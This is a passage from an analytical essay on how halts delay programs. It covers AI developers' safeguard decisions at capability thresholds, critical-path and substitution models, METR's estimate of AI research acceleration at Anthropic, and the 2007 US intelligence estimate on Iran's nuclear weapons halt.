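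A test can also be too hard to be useful. About 94% of all participants failed on the main measure of the laboratory trial, which made any difference between the groups hard to see. Partial credit helps, which is why the 22 recorded steps were worth tracking. Researchers planning the next trial at least know roughly how novices perform without AI, which experts had disagreed about.

### Acting on an unclear result

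Developers often have to decide on safeguards before the evidence is clear, and many now do so as soon as they can no longer show that a model is below a threshold. The Hindustan Times reports that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their precautions because they could not rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training make biological weapons.

When a company says it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability, it is describing its evidence. It might say this because a model has done something alarming, or because the benchmark that used to show a safe result is now saturated. Only the alarming behaviour is a sign that the model has the capability, but there is a good argument for acting early in both cases. Missing a dangerous capability usually does more harm than taking unnecessary precautions, and METR notes that safeguards can take months to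 build. Precautions also have a downside, since filters tend to block some legitimate scientific questions.

Astra went from an unclear result to a definite one in less than a month. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety rules. A model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them, without human help.
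- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish when given only a general goal.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections and ran more tests. In one test, experts had the model attack a well-protected web browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so.

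This claim is stronger than the one in August, and it rests on evidence of what the model had done, mainly actions of the kind described in the first condition. Deciding whether that condition is met still takes some judgement, since it refers to "many" critical systems and the company described attacks on two. OpenAI had also tested Astra with a level of access meant for security specialists, so the findings show what the model can do with fewer restrictions. An ordinary user would not get the same help.

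A company can also treat a model as having passed one threshold but not the next, as Anthropic does with two weapons thresholds in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document that reports the model's safety tests. A company can apply the safeguards for the lower threshold as a precaution, without settling whether the model has reached that threshold. But to leave out the safeguards for the higher one, it needs a positive reason to think that the model falls short, and all the doubts about failed tests apply to that reason.

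It would help developers to decide before a test what they would do in response to each possible result. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people how the laboratory trial should affect their estimates of biological risk. They predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. These are opinions about a hypothetical result, but developers can use them to plan. The participants' estimates also moved considerably closer together after they saw the actual result and each other's forecasts.

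The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, and AI companies launched four new leading models while it was running. METR therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quick tests that companies run before each release. If a trial showed that a model was more dangerous than expected, its developer could tighten the safeguards after release. This works only while the developer controls access to the model, because a company can't take back weights it has published for anyone to download.

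## Working out what a halt does to the finishing date

Tests of single requirements help an assessor see what a program still lacks. To estimate when the program will finish, the assessor also needs to know how long each missing requirement will take and which ones have to wait for others. The assessor can then work out the effect of a halt mostly by arithmetic, and the delay is often much shorter than the halt.

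### The critical path

Project managers work this out with the *critical path method*. They list every task in a project, estimate how long each will take, note which tasks must wait for others, and find the chain of dependent tasks that takes longest, called the critical path. The project can't finish before that chain does, so a delay to any task on it delays the whole project.

In a hypothetical program with three requirements, A, B and C, a separate team works on each from the first day. A takes 48 months, B takes 12 and C takes 30. The program finishes at month 48, when A is ready, so A is the pacing requirement. B is ready 36 months earlier and C 18 months earlier. These margins are their *slack*, the length of time work on each can stop before the finishing date moves.

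Now suppose the B team stops for 24 months. B is ready at month 36 instead of month 12, which is still a year ahead of A, and the halt costs the program nothing. A stop of 40 months would move B to month 52 and make the program 4 months late. Stopping A for just 6 months costs 6, because A has no slack. The rule for a single halt is:

delay to the program = length of the halt − slack (or zero, if the slack is longer)

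The 6-month stop in A delays the finishing date more than the 40-month stop in B, so length is a poor guide to how serious a halt is. Like the stop in B, a halt in weapons design has little effect on the finishing date while uranium enrichment is the pacing requirement, as it probably was in Iran.

The delays from several halts don't add up. If B stops for 40 months and C for 20, B is ready at month 52 and C at month 50, so the program is 4 months late, the same as if only B had stopped. A delay to A also gives the other two more slack. If A is held up for 6 months, B could stop for 42 months without delaying the program further.

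Slack can also run out without any halt. B takes only a year, so the managers might leave it until month 36 to save money or avoid attention. From then on B has no slack, and a 24-month halt delays the finishing date by the full 24 months. An outsider who sees no work on B for three years may not know whether the program has halted it or scheduled it late.

Work done in sequence has much less slack. If the B team can't begin until C is finished, the two form a 42-month chain and share 6 months of slack. The 24-month halt in B would then delay the finish by 18 months. If all three requirements had to be met one after another, the program would take 90 months, and every halt would delay the finish by its full length. Training a single AI model is mostly sequential, since reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. A halt in reinforcement learning delays that model by about as long as the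 halt lasts, even if the company can keep working on its next model.

The same method shows the limit on how much time a program can save by working faster. If new tools halved the time needed for A, the program would finish at month 30, when C is ready, and save 18 months instead of 24. If the tools halved all three times, the program would finish at month 24 and B's slack would shrink from 36 months to 18. A 24-month halt in B, which would have caused no delay before, would then delay the program by 6 months. An assessor who worked out the slack a few years ago therefore needs to recalculate it if the program has sped up since.

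### When nobody knows how long the work will take

All these figures treat the durations as known, which they seldom are. Suppose B usually takes 12 months, but one time in ten it takes 30. Without a halt, the longer time wouldn't delay the program, because A takes 48 months anyway. After a 24-month halt, though, B is ready at month 36 in nine cases out of ten and at month 54 in the tenth, which makes the program 6 months late. The expected delay from the halt is a tenth of 6 months, or about 18 days. That is small but not zero, and a longer halt or a less predictable task would increase it.

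A might also finish earlier than planned. If a breakthrough let A finish in month 30, the program would have to wait 6 more months for a B team that had stopped for 24 months. So a halt in a requirement with plenty of slack mostly makes the program less able to absorb setbacks and benefit from breakthroughs.

Uncertainty about how long each requirement will take also makes a program finish later, on average, than the separate estimates suggest. If two requirements are each equally likely to take 40 or 56 months, independently of each other, each takes 48 months on average. But the program has to wait for the slower one, and there is a three in four chance that at least one takes 56 months, so the average finishing date is month 52. An assessor who enters only the average for each requirement will predict too early a finishing date, and may also be too sure about which requirement is pacing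 the program. It is usually better to give each requirement a probability of finishing last.

### Studies of how to delay a first nuclear weapon

Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School applied this kind of scheduling to nuclear programs in the 2000s. *How to optimally interdict a belligerent project to develop a nuclear weapon* (Skroch, 2004) presents a large project-management model of a state seeking its first weapon. The model includes alternative ways to reach some milestones and calculates how the state could finish sooner by speeding up critical tasks.

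*Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon* (Harney, Brown and colleagues, 2006) treats weapon development as an industrial project, from refining ore to final assembly, and sets out how its tasks depend on one another. The state it describes can save time by choosing a production technology that is quicker but uses more of its limited resources, or by putting more resources into the critical tasks. Both options matter for judging a halt, because a program that loses time in one place may be able to recover some of it in another.

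The later study, *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2009), models an opponent who tries to cause the delay. The state tries to finish as quickly as it can, while an "interdictor" with limited resources chooses the actions that delay it longest. Brown and colleagues solve this as a *max-min* problem. For each set of actions open to the interdictor, the calculation finds the state's fastest remaining schedule, then picks the set for which that schedule finishes latest.

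The best requirement to stop can be one other than the pacing requirement. If the example program had a second method for A that cost more and took 51 months, an interdictor who could stop one requirement for 24 months, starting on the first day, would do better to stop C than A. Stopping A, which has no slack, would delay the program by only 3 months because the state would switch to the second method. Stopping C would delay the program by 6 months, even though C has 18 months of slack, because C has no alternative method and would not be ready until month 54.

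*Interdiction Games on Markovian PERT Networks* studies the same contest with uncertain task durations. (PERT is a scheduling technique for projects whose tasks have uncertain lengths.) The paper compares an interdictor who commits to a plan at the start with one who adapts it as the project goes along. Waiting lets the interdictor see which tasks are running late, and delaying those further is more likely to move the finishing date. But a task may be finished before the interdictor acts.

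These scheduling models are only as accurate as the list of tasks and durations entered into them, and an outsider usually has to estimate both. Even if those estimates are rough, the assessor should compare the old schedule with the best new one the program could adopt, not with the old schedule plus the length of the halt.

### Replacing one input with another

A program can also adapt within a single requirement. A program short of computing power might use more researchers to find more efficient methods, and one short of researchers might run more experiments with less thought about each. How well this works depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, usually written σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another.

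Economists often describe it with the constant-elasticity production function. For two inputs of equal weight, such as computing power K and labour L, it is:

output = (½K^r + ½L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Both inputs start at 1, so output starts at 1 as well. Now cut computing power to a tenth. With σ = 2, r is ½, and output is (½ × 0.316 + ½)², or 43% of what it was. With σ = 0.5, r is −1, and output is 1/(½ × 10 + ½), or only 18%. The table adds two more elasticities and shows what happens when the input disappears or grows tenfold. (At σ = 1 the formula above doesn't work, and output is the square root of K times the square root of L.)

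| Elasticity σ | Output with one input at a tenth | Output with that input at zero | Output with that input ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 0% | 182% |
| 1 | 32% | 0% | 316% |
| 2 | 43% | 25% | 433% |

Output survives the complete loss of an input only if σ is above 1. Economists call inputs with σ above 1 substitutes and those with σ below 1 complements. When inputs are complements, there is also a limit to how much a program can gain from adding more of one. At σ = 0.5, even an unlimited supply of one input can at most double output.

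These percentages determine the delay. Suppose the team working on the pacing requirement loses nine tenths of its computing power for 6 months. With σ = 2, it still does 2.6 months' worth of work and falls 3.4 months behind. With σ = 0.5, it does 1.1 months' worth and falls 4.9 months behind. The assessor then subtracts any slack, as before.

The elasticity depends on how long the halt lasts, even though the formula treats it as constant. A team can rearrange very little in the first week, but after a year it may have hired different people and changed its methods. The formula is also least reliable when an input is close to zero, because data from programs with so little of an input are rare.

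### Computing power and research labour in AI

The elasticity matters a lot in AI research because AI models are starting to do some of the researchers' work. If this labour can replace computing power, progress could speed up considerably even when the supply of chips grows no faster than before. Otherwise, a shortage of chips will limit progress, however many AI models do research at a company. The elasticity also determines how much a halt in either labour or computing power would slow a company down.

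Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made what they describe as the first estimate of σ from data on leading AI developers. In their baseline model, computing power and labour are strong substitutes. But in an alternative model, which allows for the growing demands of experiments at the scale of the largest AI models, σ is about zero, so the two are needed in nearly fixed proportions.

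The disagreement comes from what counts as a unit of research computing power. Suppose a company has ten times as many chips for research as it had a few years ago, and its biggest models take ten times as much computing power to train. The company has far more computing power per researcher than before if the unit is a chip, and has apparently managed to use it in place of people. But its computing power hasn't grown if the unit is a full-size experiment, because it can run only as many of those as before.

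The right way of counting depends on whether small experiments reliably predict what will happen in large models. If they do, more thinking and better-chosen experiments can make up for a lack of chips. But if many ideas work in small models and then fail in large ones, researchers still have to run the large experiments. Each case probably holds for some ideas. Whitfill and Wu warn that their measures of research computing power and wages are limited, and they hope to settle the question with randomised trials.

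*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a review from September 2026, helps explain why one elasticity may never be enough. (Recursive self-improvement means AI systems developing better AI systems, which then do the same.) Cunningham and colleagues (2026) separate the computing power that a company uses for experiments, for training its main models and for running AI models as research assistants. Any of these could become a bottleneck on its own if it is a strong complement to the rest. So could human labour, if AI agents can help with only some parts of the research. They also report an unresolved dispute between researchers who expect a shortage of high-quality data to hold models back and others who argue that most improvements in method let developers get more out of the data they have. They conclude that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research doesn't yet sustain itself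 but is getting stronger.

Chips can move between these uses fairly easily, at least compared with people. A company that stops a big training run still has the computing power set aside for that run, and can use it for experiments or research assistants instead. To estimate how much such a halt delays the finishing date, an assessor has to ask how the company uses the chips in the meantime.

A similar question arises with human and AI labour. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a large number of tasks that are complements, some of which only humans can do. Better technology lets AI models do more work with the same computing power and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. Because the tasks are complements, cheap AI labour on the tasks it can already do runs into the limit shown in the table, so shrinking the human share becomes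 increasingly important. But the model leaves out computing power for experiments, which is where Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

Another approach is to measure what has happened so far, though results for individual workers differ a lot. In trials by METR (2026) in early 2025, software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. In a later round, returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks from the study that they didn't want to do without AI, even at $50 an hour. AI would tend to help most with those tasks.

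Anthropic has reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. In a July 2026 METR note, Thomas Kwa used production functions to work out what this implies for a researcher's total output. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and σ is 1, producing eight times as much code multiplies total output by the square root of 8, or about 2.83. Other values of σ gave multipliers between 2.75 and 2.91. When he allowed AI to speed up unimportant code more than important code, the range fell to 2.33–2.66.

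The eightfold figure is also evidence about the elasticity. If researchers needed code and other work in strictly fixed proportions, they could use at most twice as much code, even if they spent all their time as efficiently as possible. The eightfold increase suggests that they found a use for more. However, the calculation assumes that an average line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. AI models may write longer programs, or programs that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write. Kwa presents the note as his own opinion and says that others at METR disagree.

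More recently, METR tried to measure how fast a whole company was improving its models. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to internal data, unreleased models' results and interviews, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week later. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the main finding is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considers this very uncertain and gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

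The estimate uses Anthropic's version of a capability index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast on this index since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power isn't the cause. It attributes most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI, but regards that figure as very uncertain too.

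Anthropic's own statements from the preceding months were lower, but they don't clearly contradict METR:

- In August, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of 2. A private version put the best estimate just below 2, as Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it.
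- In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.
- The later card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times. METR explains that its own figure is higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

The September figure was a minimum, so METR's estimate of 1.9 is consistent with it, and 1.5 is also the bottom of METR's interval. The August statement was about the effect of AI alone. If Anthropic now moves at twice its old speed and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, it would move at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI. AI therefore makes the company about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is still below 2. Both ranges are too wide for this to show that Anthropic was right, and in a separate review METR found it plausible that the company's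 models had already crossed its early-warning threshold by mid-July.

The factor of 2 warrants caution. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, on which AI models may improve faster than on others, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, reports that other choices in the analysis give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure is 1.4 when the data include models from all developers. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that publishing it might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He may well be right, but readers can't check the conclusion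 without that evidence.

In informal polls, employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as normal. METR gave these answers very little weight. Even if accurate, they wouldn't imply that the company moves 12 times as fast. With equal weights and no extra computing power, 12 times the labour gives 1.85 times the output if σ = 0.5, and 5 times if σ = 2. The 1.85 figure is close to METR's 1.9 only by coincidence, because of the weights chosen here, so the match doesn't provide an estimate of σ.

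METR's finding is some evidence against the most pessimistic view of computing power, which is that research needs labour and computing power in fixed proportions and computing power is the scarcer. If that were true, adding AI labour would have achieved nothing. But the finding about computing power covers only training, so Anthropic may have used more of it for experiments or for running its research assistants. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about this several times during the work and has little confidence in the conclusion.

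We can also use these numbers to estimate roughly how much time a company would lose if it stopped using AI in its research while its people carried on. If its speed fell from 2 to 1.2 times the old rate for 6 months, it would do the work that now takes it 3.6 months, a loss of 2.4 months. The real loss might be larger at first, since people who have organised their work around AI would need time to readjust.

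### What the program keeps, and catching up

So far, we have assumed that a halted team resumes exactly where it stopped, which is reasonable when a halt only prevents additions. For example, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. A postponement like this leaves the company's existing models, data and methods untouched.

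A halt that destroys finished work sets a team back further. Suppose the A team is halfway through its 48 months when it has to stop for 6 months and also loses half of what it has done. It then has 36 months of work left instead of 24, and the program finishes at month 66. The delay is 18 months, 6 for the stop and 12 for the repeated work. If B is halfway through when it stops for 24 months and loses everything, it is ready at month 42, and the program still finishes on time because B's slack covers both the stop and the repeated work.

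Many real halts fall between these two cases, because what a team has built can decay while nobody works on it. Specialists take other jobs, equipment deteriorates, and the people who remain forget details that nobody wrote down. In AI, a saved model doesn't wear out, but it can become outdated, and computing time that goes unused can't be recovered. After an order to stop, one program may dismantle its factory while another locks its drawings in a cabinet, and the second can restart much sooner.

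After a restart, a program can also make up some of the lost time. If the A team stops for 6 months with 24 months of work left and then works 20% faster, it finishes that work in 20 months and ends up only 2 months late. To recover all 6 months, it would have to work a third faster. The extra speed might come from money and materials that piled up during the halt, from planning that continued on paper, or from methods that other people developed in the meantime.

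Adding people to a team usually speeds it up less than proportionally, because they duplicate some of each other's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* includes this effect as a "stepping-on-toes" parameter, which is the exponent on research effort in the formula for the rate of progress. If the parameter were 0.5, doubling a team's effort would make it only 1.41 times as fast, and the A team would need 78% more effort to work a third faster. A program can add that much effort more easily for one important requirement than for all of them, which is one reason a complete halt is harder to recover from than a partial one.

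During a partial halt, engineers who can no longer work on B can help with A, if they have the right skills. If they shortened A by 3 months, and B resumed after its 24-month stop, the program would finish at month 45, earlier than it would have without the halt.

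## The 2007 United States estimate on Iran's nuclear program

American intelligence agencies had to interpret a real partial halt in 2007, when they learned that Iran had stopped designing a nuclear weapon about four years earlier. Iran was still enriching uranium, after a suspension that ended in January 2006. The agencies set out their findings in a national intelligence estimate, the most authoritative kind of report they write together, and on 3 December 2007 the government published its summary, the *key judgements*. In the first sentence, the agencies judged "with high confidence" that "in fall 2003, Tehran halted its nuclear weapons program". (Confidence here describes how good the evidence is, as distinct from how probable the event is.)

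President George W. Bush called this "eye-popping". Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, called the estimate a "great victory" for his country. Yet the agencies had not changed their view of when Iran could have enough uranium for a bomb.

### What the agencies counted as the program

The agencies defined "nuclear weapons program" in a footnote to the first sentence as weapon design, weaponization and secret work on converting and enriching uranium. They excluded the enrichment that Iran had declared to international inspectors and described as civilian. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactor fuel or, if they enrich it further, for a bomb.

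Treverton, who studied the case for the CIA, reprints the key judgements in full. The table sorts their main findings by type of work.

| Type of work | Part of the "program"? | What the agencies reported |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon design and weaponization | Yes | Halted in fall 2003 (high confidence) and not restarted by mid-2007 (moderate confidence) |
| Secret conversion and enrichment of uranium | Yes | Probably halted in fall 2003 and probably not restarted by mid-2007 |
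| Declared enrichment | No | Resumed in January 2006, with enough material for a weapon probably at some time from 2010 to 2015 |
| Missiles that could carry a weapon | No | Not covered |

Declared enrichment mattered most to when Iran could finish a weapon, because producing enough enriched uranium would take several more years. Analysts generally estimated that turning the uranium into a weapon would take about six months, so the design work could pause for years without delaying the finishing date.

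The agencies' own dates bear this out. In May 2005, when they still believed that Iran was determined to build a weapon, they thought it unlikely to have one before the early to middle 2010s. In 2007 they put the earliest possible date for enough highly enriched uranium at late 2009, called that very unlikely, and thought 2010 to 2015 more probable. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not expect it before 2013. (The 2005 date was for a weapon and the 2007 dates were for the material. But in 2005 the agencies had also written that Iran could have the material by the end of the decade if it worked faster than it had so far.)

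Thomas Fingar, who oversaw the estimate as chair of the National Intelligence Council, expected officials to tell the press that the timeline for the uranium had not changed, and that this was "the pacing element in Iran's program". The key judgements give the dates for the uranium, compare them with those from 2005 and mention twice that enrichment was continuing. They leave out that the uranium would determine how soon Iran could have a weapon, which Treverton considers the clearest failure of context in the document. A specialist would have known this, but other readers could easily conclude that Iran was now further from a bomb. The agencies also published no date for a finished weapon, which would have shown whether the halt had changed it.

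The omission had consequences because declared enrichment was also the main target of American policy. In 2006 the United Nations Security Council demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium, then imposed sanctions. Iran was still defying that demand when the estimate came out, but Bush noted that European, Russian and Chinese support for new sanctions faded afterwards.

### How the agencies wrote it

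The National Intelligence Council decided in late 2006 to update its assessment of Iran. Congress then required an estimate by law, because some members feared the administration was preparing for war. By early June 2007 the analysts had a nearly final draft, which reached much the same conclusions as in 2005, including that Iran was seeking nuclear weapons.

But that year a long effort to collect more intelligence began to produce new information, and the analysts did not know at first whether to trust it. One worry was that Iran had planted it. The analysts postponed the estimate, checked the new material against the old and went back over their earlier judgements. The finished estimate ran to 140 pages with 1,500 source notes, and an annex set out other explanations for what the agencies had learned. Under rules introduced after the failed 2002 estimate on Iraq, the agencies that had collected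 the intelligence also had to formally review their own sources. Michael Hayden, the CIA director, recalled spending several afternoons challenging the two lead authors to prove their conclusion.

All this work went into getting the finding right. The authors gave much less thought to how the public would read it, because they did not expect the public to see it. The heads of the agencies began their meeting on 27 November 2007 by deciding not to publish any of the estimate. They were reviewing a secret document for senior officials who already knew the subject. The agencies' new standards required estimates to draw attention to changed judgements, and the halt was by far the biggest change, so the estimate opened with it. The next finding, made with moderate-to-high confidence, was that Iran was at least keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons.

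Bush heard the conclusions the next day and decided over the weekend to publish the key judgements after all. The United States had spent years using its intelligence to persuade other governments to put pressure on Iran, so it had good reason to tell them that its assessment had changed. Vice President Dick Cheney gave a more practical reason: "Everything leaks."

Stephen Hadley, Bush's national security adviser, felt he could not rewrite the text for the public, because the 2005 conclusion was already public and Congress, which had the secret version, would have accused the administration of manipulating the published one. The published judgements therefore differed from the secret ones only in very minor wording. When Hadley briefed reporters that Monday, he began with the evidence that Iran had run a secret weapons program, but they asked him why the government had been wrong for two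 years.

### The critics and the replies

*How Much Does Weaponization Matter?* (Clawson, 2007), published the day after the estimate, argued that Iran had only changed the order of its work, which did not slow it "by a single day". Iran could finish the hardest part openly and return to the weapon later. Clawson cited Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations. ElBaradei thought Iran would need only "a few months" to produce a weapon once it had completed its declared facilities. Clawson also suggested that Iran may have stopped the secret work because doing so caused no delay and made inspectors less likely to discover what it was doing.

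The agencies largely agreed with him about timing, as Fingar's plan for the briefing shows. They had also left more room for his view of Iran's motives than the first sentence suggests. They wrote that they did not know whether Iran currently intended to develop nuclear weapons, and that it had the capacity to produce them eventually if it chose to. But "by a single day" goes too far, because it assumes that Iran would restart the weapons work soon enough and could pick up roughly where it had stopped. Iran's leaders might never decide to restart. The halt was some evidence about whether Iran would build a weapon, though it revealed little about how soon Iran could have one.

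*The Iran National Intelligence Estimate* (Phillips, 2008), written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, mainly criticized the footnote. Phillips reported that nuclear experts had called its definition "ludicrously narrow". James Schlesinger, a former CIA director and defense secretary, called the production of bomb material "the long pole in the tent". Phillips noted that Iran had "declared" its enrichment plant at Natanz only after an opposition group exposed it in 2002. He also saw no civilian need for the plant's 3,000 centrifuges, let alone the 54,000 that Iran planned. Iran had one power reactor under construction, and Russia had agreed to supply all its fuel.

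There was a reasonable argument for the narrow definition. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows civilian nuclear programs, and the agencies were trying to find out whether Iran intended to build a weapon. If they had counted all enrichment as weapons work, they would have assumed that it did. The published judgements record Iran's decision to resume enrichment in a single sentence, although Phillips writes that they leave it out. His complaint about emphasis is much stronger, because most people would expect a "nuclear weapons program" to include the centrifuges that could make the material for a weapon, and the agencies corrected that impression only in a footnote.

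Phillips also collected suspicions that Iran had deceived the United States. An unnamed British official thought that Iranian officers, knowing that foreign spies were listening to their phones, might have said false things on purpose. The American analysts had looked for this kind of deception, though nobody outside could check how well. By spreading a false story about a halt in 2003, Iran would also have admitted that it had a weapons program until then. Six days after the estimate came out, Iran's Foreign Ministry publicly denied having had one, according to Iran Watch's *U.S. National Intelligence Estimate on Iran Concludes that Iran's Nuclear Weapon Effort* (2007). This makes deception less likely, though a government might accept the embarrassment of such an admission in return for relief from sanctions.

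The agencies had high confidence that Iran halted the program mainly because of international scrutiny and pressure after its secret nuclear work was exposed. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, accepted that Iran had halted the program but questioned this explanation. He pointed out that American troops had by then occupied Afghanistan and overthrown Saddam Hussein in Iraq, both on Iran's borders, and that the United States had justified the Iraq war as necessary to remove weapons of mass destruction. Iran's leaders might have halted the program simply because they feared that the United States would attack them next.

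The opposition group revealed the secret sites in August 2002, the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, and the IAEA reported Iran's violations that June, so both pressures were building at once and may well have worked together. The agencies published no evidence that would separate their effects, and their high confidence about the cause of the halt is harder to accept than their high confidence that it happened. As Squassoni noted at the time, information on capabilities is much easier to collect than information on intentions.

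The cause of a halt matters for predicting how long it will last. If scrutiny and diplomacy caused Iran's halt, more of both might extend it, as the agencies suggested. If Iran had mainly feared an invasion, the halt might end as that fear faded, and by 2008 critics were pointing out that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had tied down the American army.

A further objection was that the agencies had taken about four years to discover the halt, so Iran might restart the program and work on it for years before they noticed. The *detection lag* is the time between a change in a program and an outsider's learning of it. In May 2005, about a year and a half after the halt, the agencies still had high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons.

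The agencies could not fully answer this objection. According to Treverton, the National Intelligence Council was not sure it would detect a restart quickly. The agencies had high confidence that the halt had lasted at least several years, but only moderate confidence that it was still in force in mid-2007. The Department of Energy and the Council also had only moderate confidence that Iran had halted the entire program, because it might have had parts they could not see. The sources that revealed the halt may have made a restart easier to detect, at least while they lasted. Inspectors could also watch the declared enrichment plants, but the agencies thought Iran would probably use secret plants to make material for a weapon.

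### How the judgement has fared

In February 2008 Michael McConnell, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate that he would change the way the estimate described Iran's program. But in January 2010 General Ronald Burgess, head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said that the estimate's main conclusions still held. James Clapper, by then the director of national intelligence, told Congress in 2011 and again in January 2012 that Iran was keeping open the option of building a weapon and that the United States did not know whether Iran would eventually do so. Treverton reports that new information and rechecks of old information tended to confirm the halt. But the agencies were largely reviewing their own work.

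The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (December 2015) provides a partly independent check on the 2007 estimate. The inspectors used their own inspections, satellite images, Iran's answers to their questions, and information from member states, some of which may have come from the United States. They concluded that Iran had an organisation suited to coordinating weapons-related work until the end of 2003. Their information indicated that Iran halted its organised effort, the AMAD Plan, late that year, recorded the work in full, and cleaned or disposed of the equipment and workplaces. Iran denied that any such program had existed.

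The inspectors also found that some work continued after 2003, though not as a coordinated effort. It included computer modelling between 2005 and 2009, which they described as incomplete and fragmented. World Nuclear News' *IAEA adopts final assessment on Iranian nuclear program* reports that none of the work before or after 2003 went beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and acquiring some relevant skills, and that the inspectors had "no credible indications" of any such work after 2009.

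This broadly supports the American judgement, but whether the agencies were entirely right again depends on what "program" means. If it means an organised effort directed by the government, Iran stopped it in 2003 and had not restarted it by 2007. But the agencies' footnote also covered "nuclear weapon design", and modelling a weapon would normally count as design. By that definition, a small part of the program was active when the estimate came out, so the Department of Energy and the Council had good reason for their reservation.

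Sanger and Broad (2015) covered the same IAEA document in a newspaper article, *Nuclear Agency Says Iran Worked on Weapons Design Until 2009*. The text reported that the coordinated effort ended in 2003, but the headline gave only the later date. Someone who read that headline and the first sentence of the 2007 estimate might think that one of them had to be wrong.

In April 2018 Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, presented documents from an archive that Israeli agents had taken from a warehouse in Tehran. Most of the material dated from the AMAD years, so it added much more evidence about the program before the halt than about what followed. Netanyahu argued that Iran had kept the archive so it could resume the work one day. His argument fits the inspectors' information that Iran had recorded everything, and complete records would make a restart quicker, but keeping them does not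 show that anyone was still using them.

The United States and the IAEA hold that Iran stopped developing warheads in 2003, but Israel and some experts still think it may have preserved key parts of the program, according to LB.ua's *Reuters* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report.

American officials were still repeating the estimate's finding more than 17 years later. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, testified that Iran "is not building a nuclear weapon" and that Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei had not reauthorised the weapons program he suspended in 2003. That June, President Donald Trump said she was wrong, according to Roll Call's *Threats hearing leaves unanswered questions on Iran war* (2026). The United States and Israel bombed Iran's enrichment plants the same month and went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026.

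The official wording in March 2026 was less consistent, and officials described Iran's activities before the new war in at least three ways:

- In its annual threat assessment, ODNI (2026), Gabbard's office, wrote that Iran "was intending to try to recover" from the devastation of its nuclear infrastructure.
- Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, told senators that Iran "was trying to recover" from the damage.
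- In her written testimony for the same hearing, she said that Iran had made no effort since June 2025 to rebuild its enrichment capability. She did not read this part aloud, according to AFP's *Iran was not rebuilding nuclear enrichment, US intelligence finds* (2026).

These statements can all be true, because nuclear infrastructure includes more than enrichment plants. But a senator who heard only the spoken version could reasonably have thought that Iran was rebuilding its capacity to make bomb material. The difference was important that month because Trump had told congressional leaders that Iran would have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks if the United States had not attacked (Time, 2026). Gabbard did not mention the 2003 suspension in her spoken statement.

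By 2025, a halt in weapons work also mattered more. Before the bombing that June, American agencies thought Iran could probably produce enough bomb-grade uranium and build a weapon within three to six months, according to The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say*. Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for ten bombs if enriched further. In 2007 it had been years away from having the material, so the pause in weapon design did not delay a weapon. By 2025 it had done much of the enrichment, and building the weapon probably accounted for a larger share of the remaining time, so a continued halt in that work could delay a weapon.

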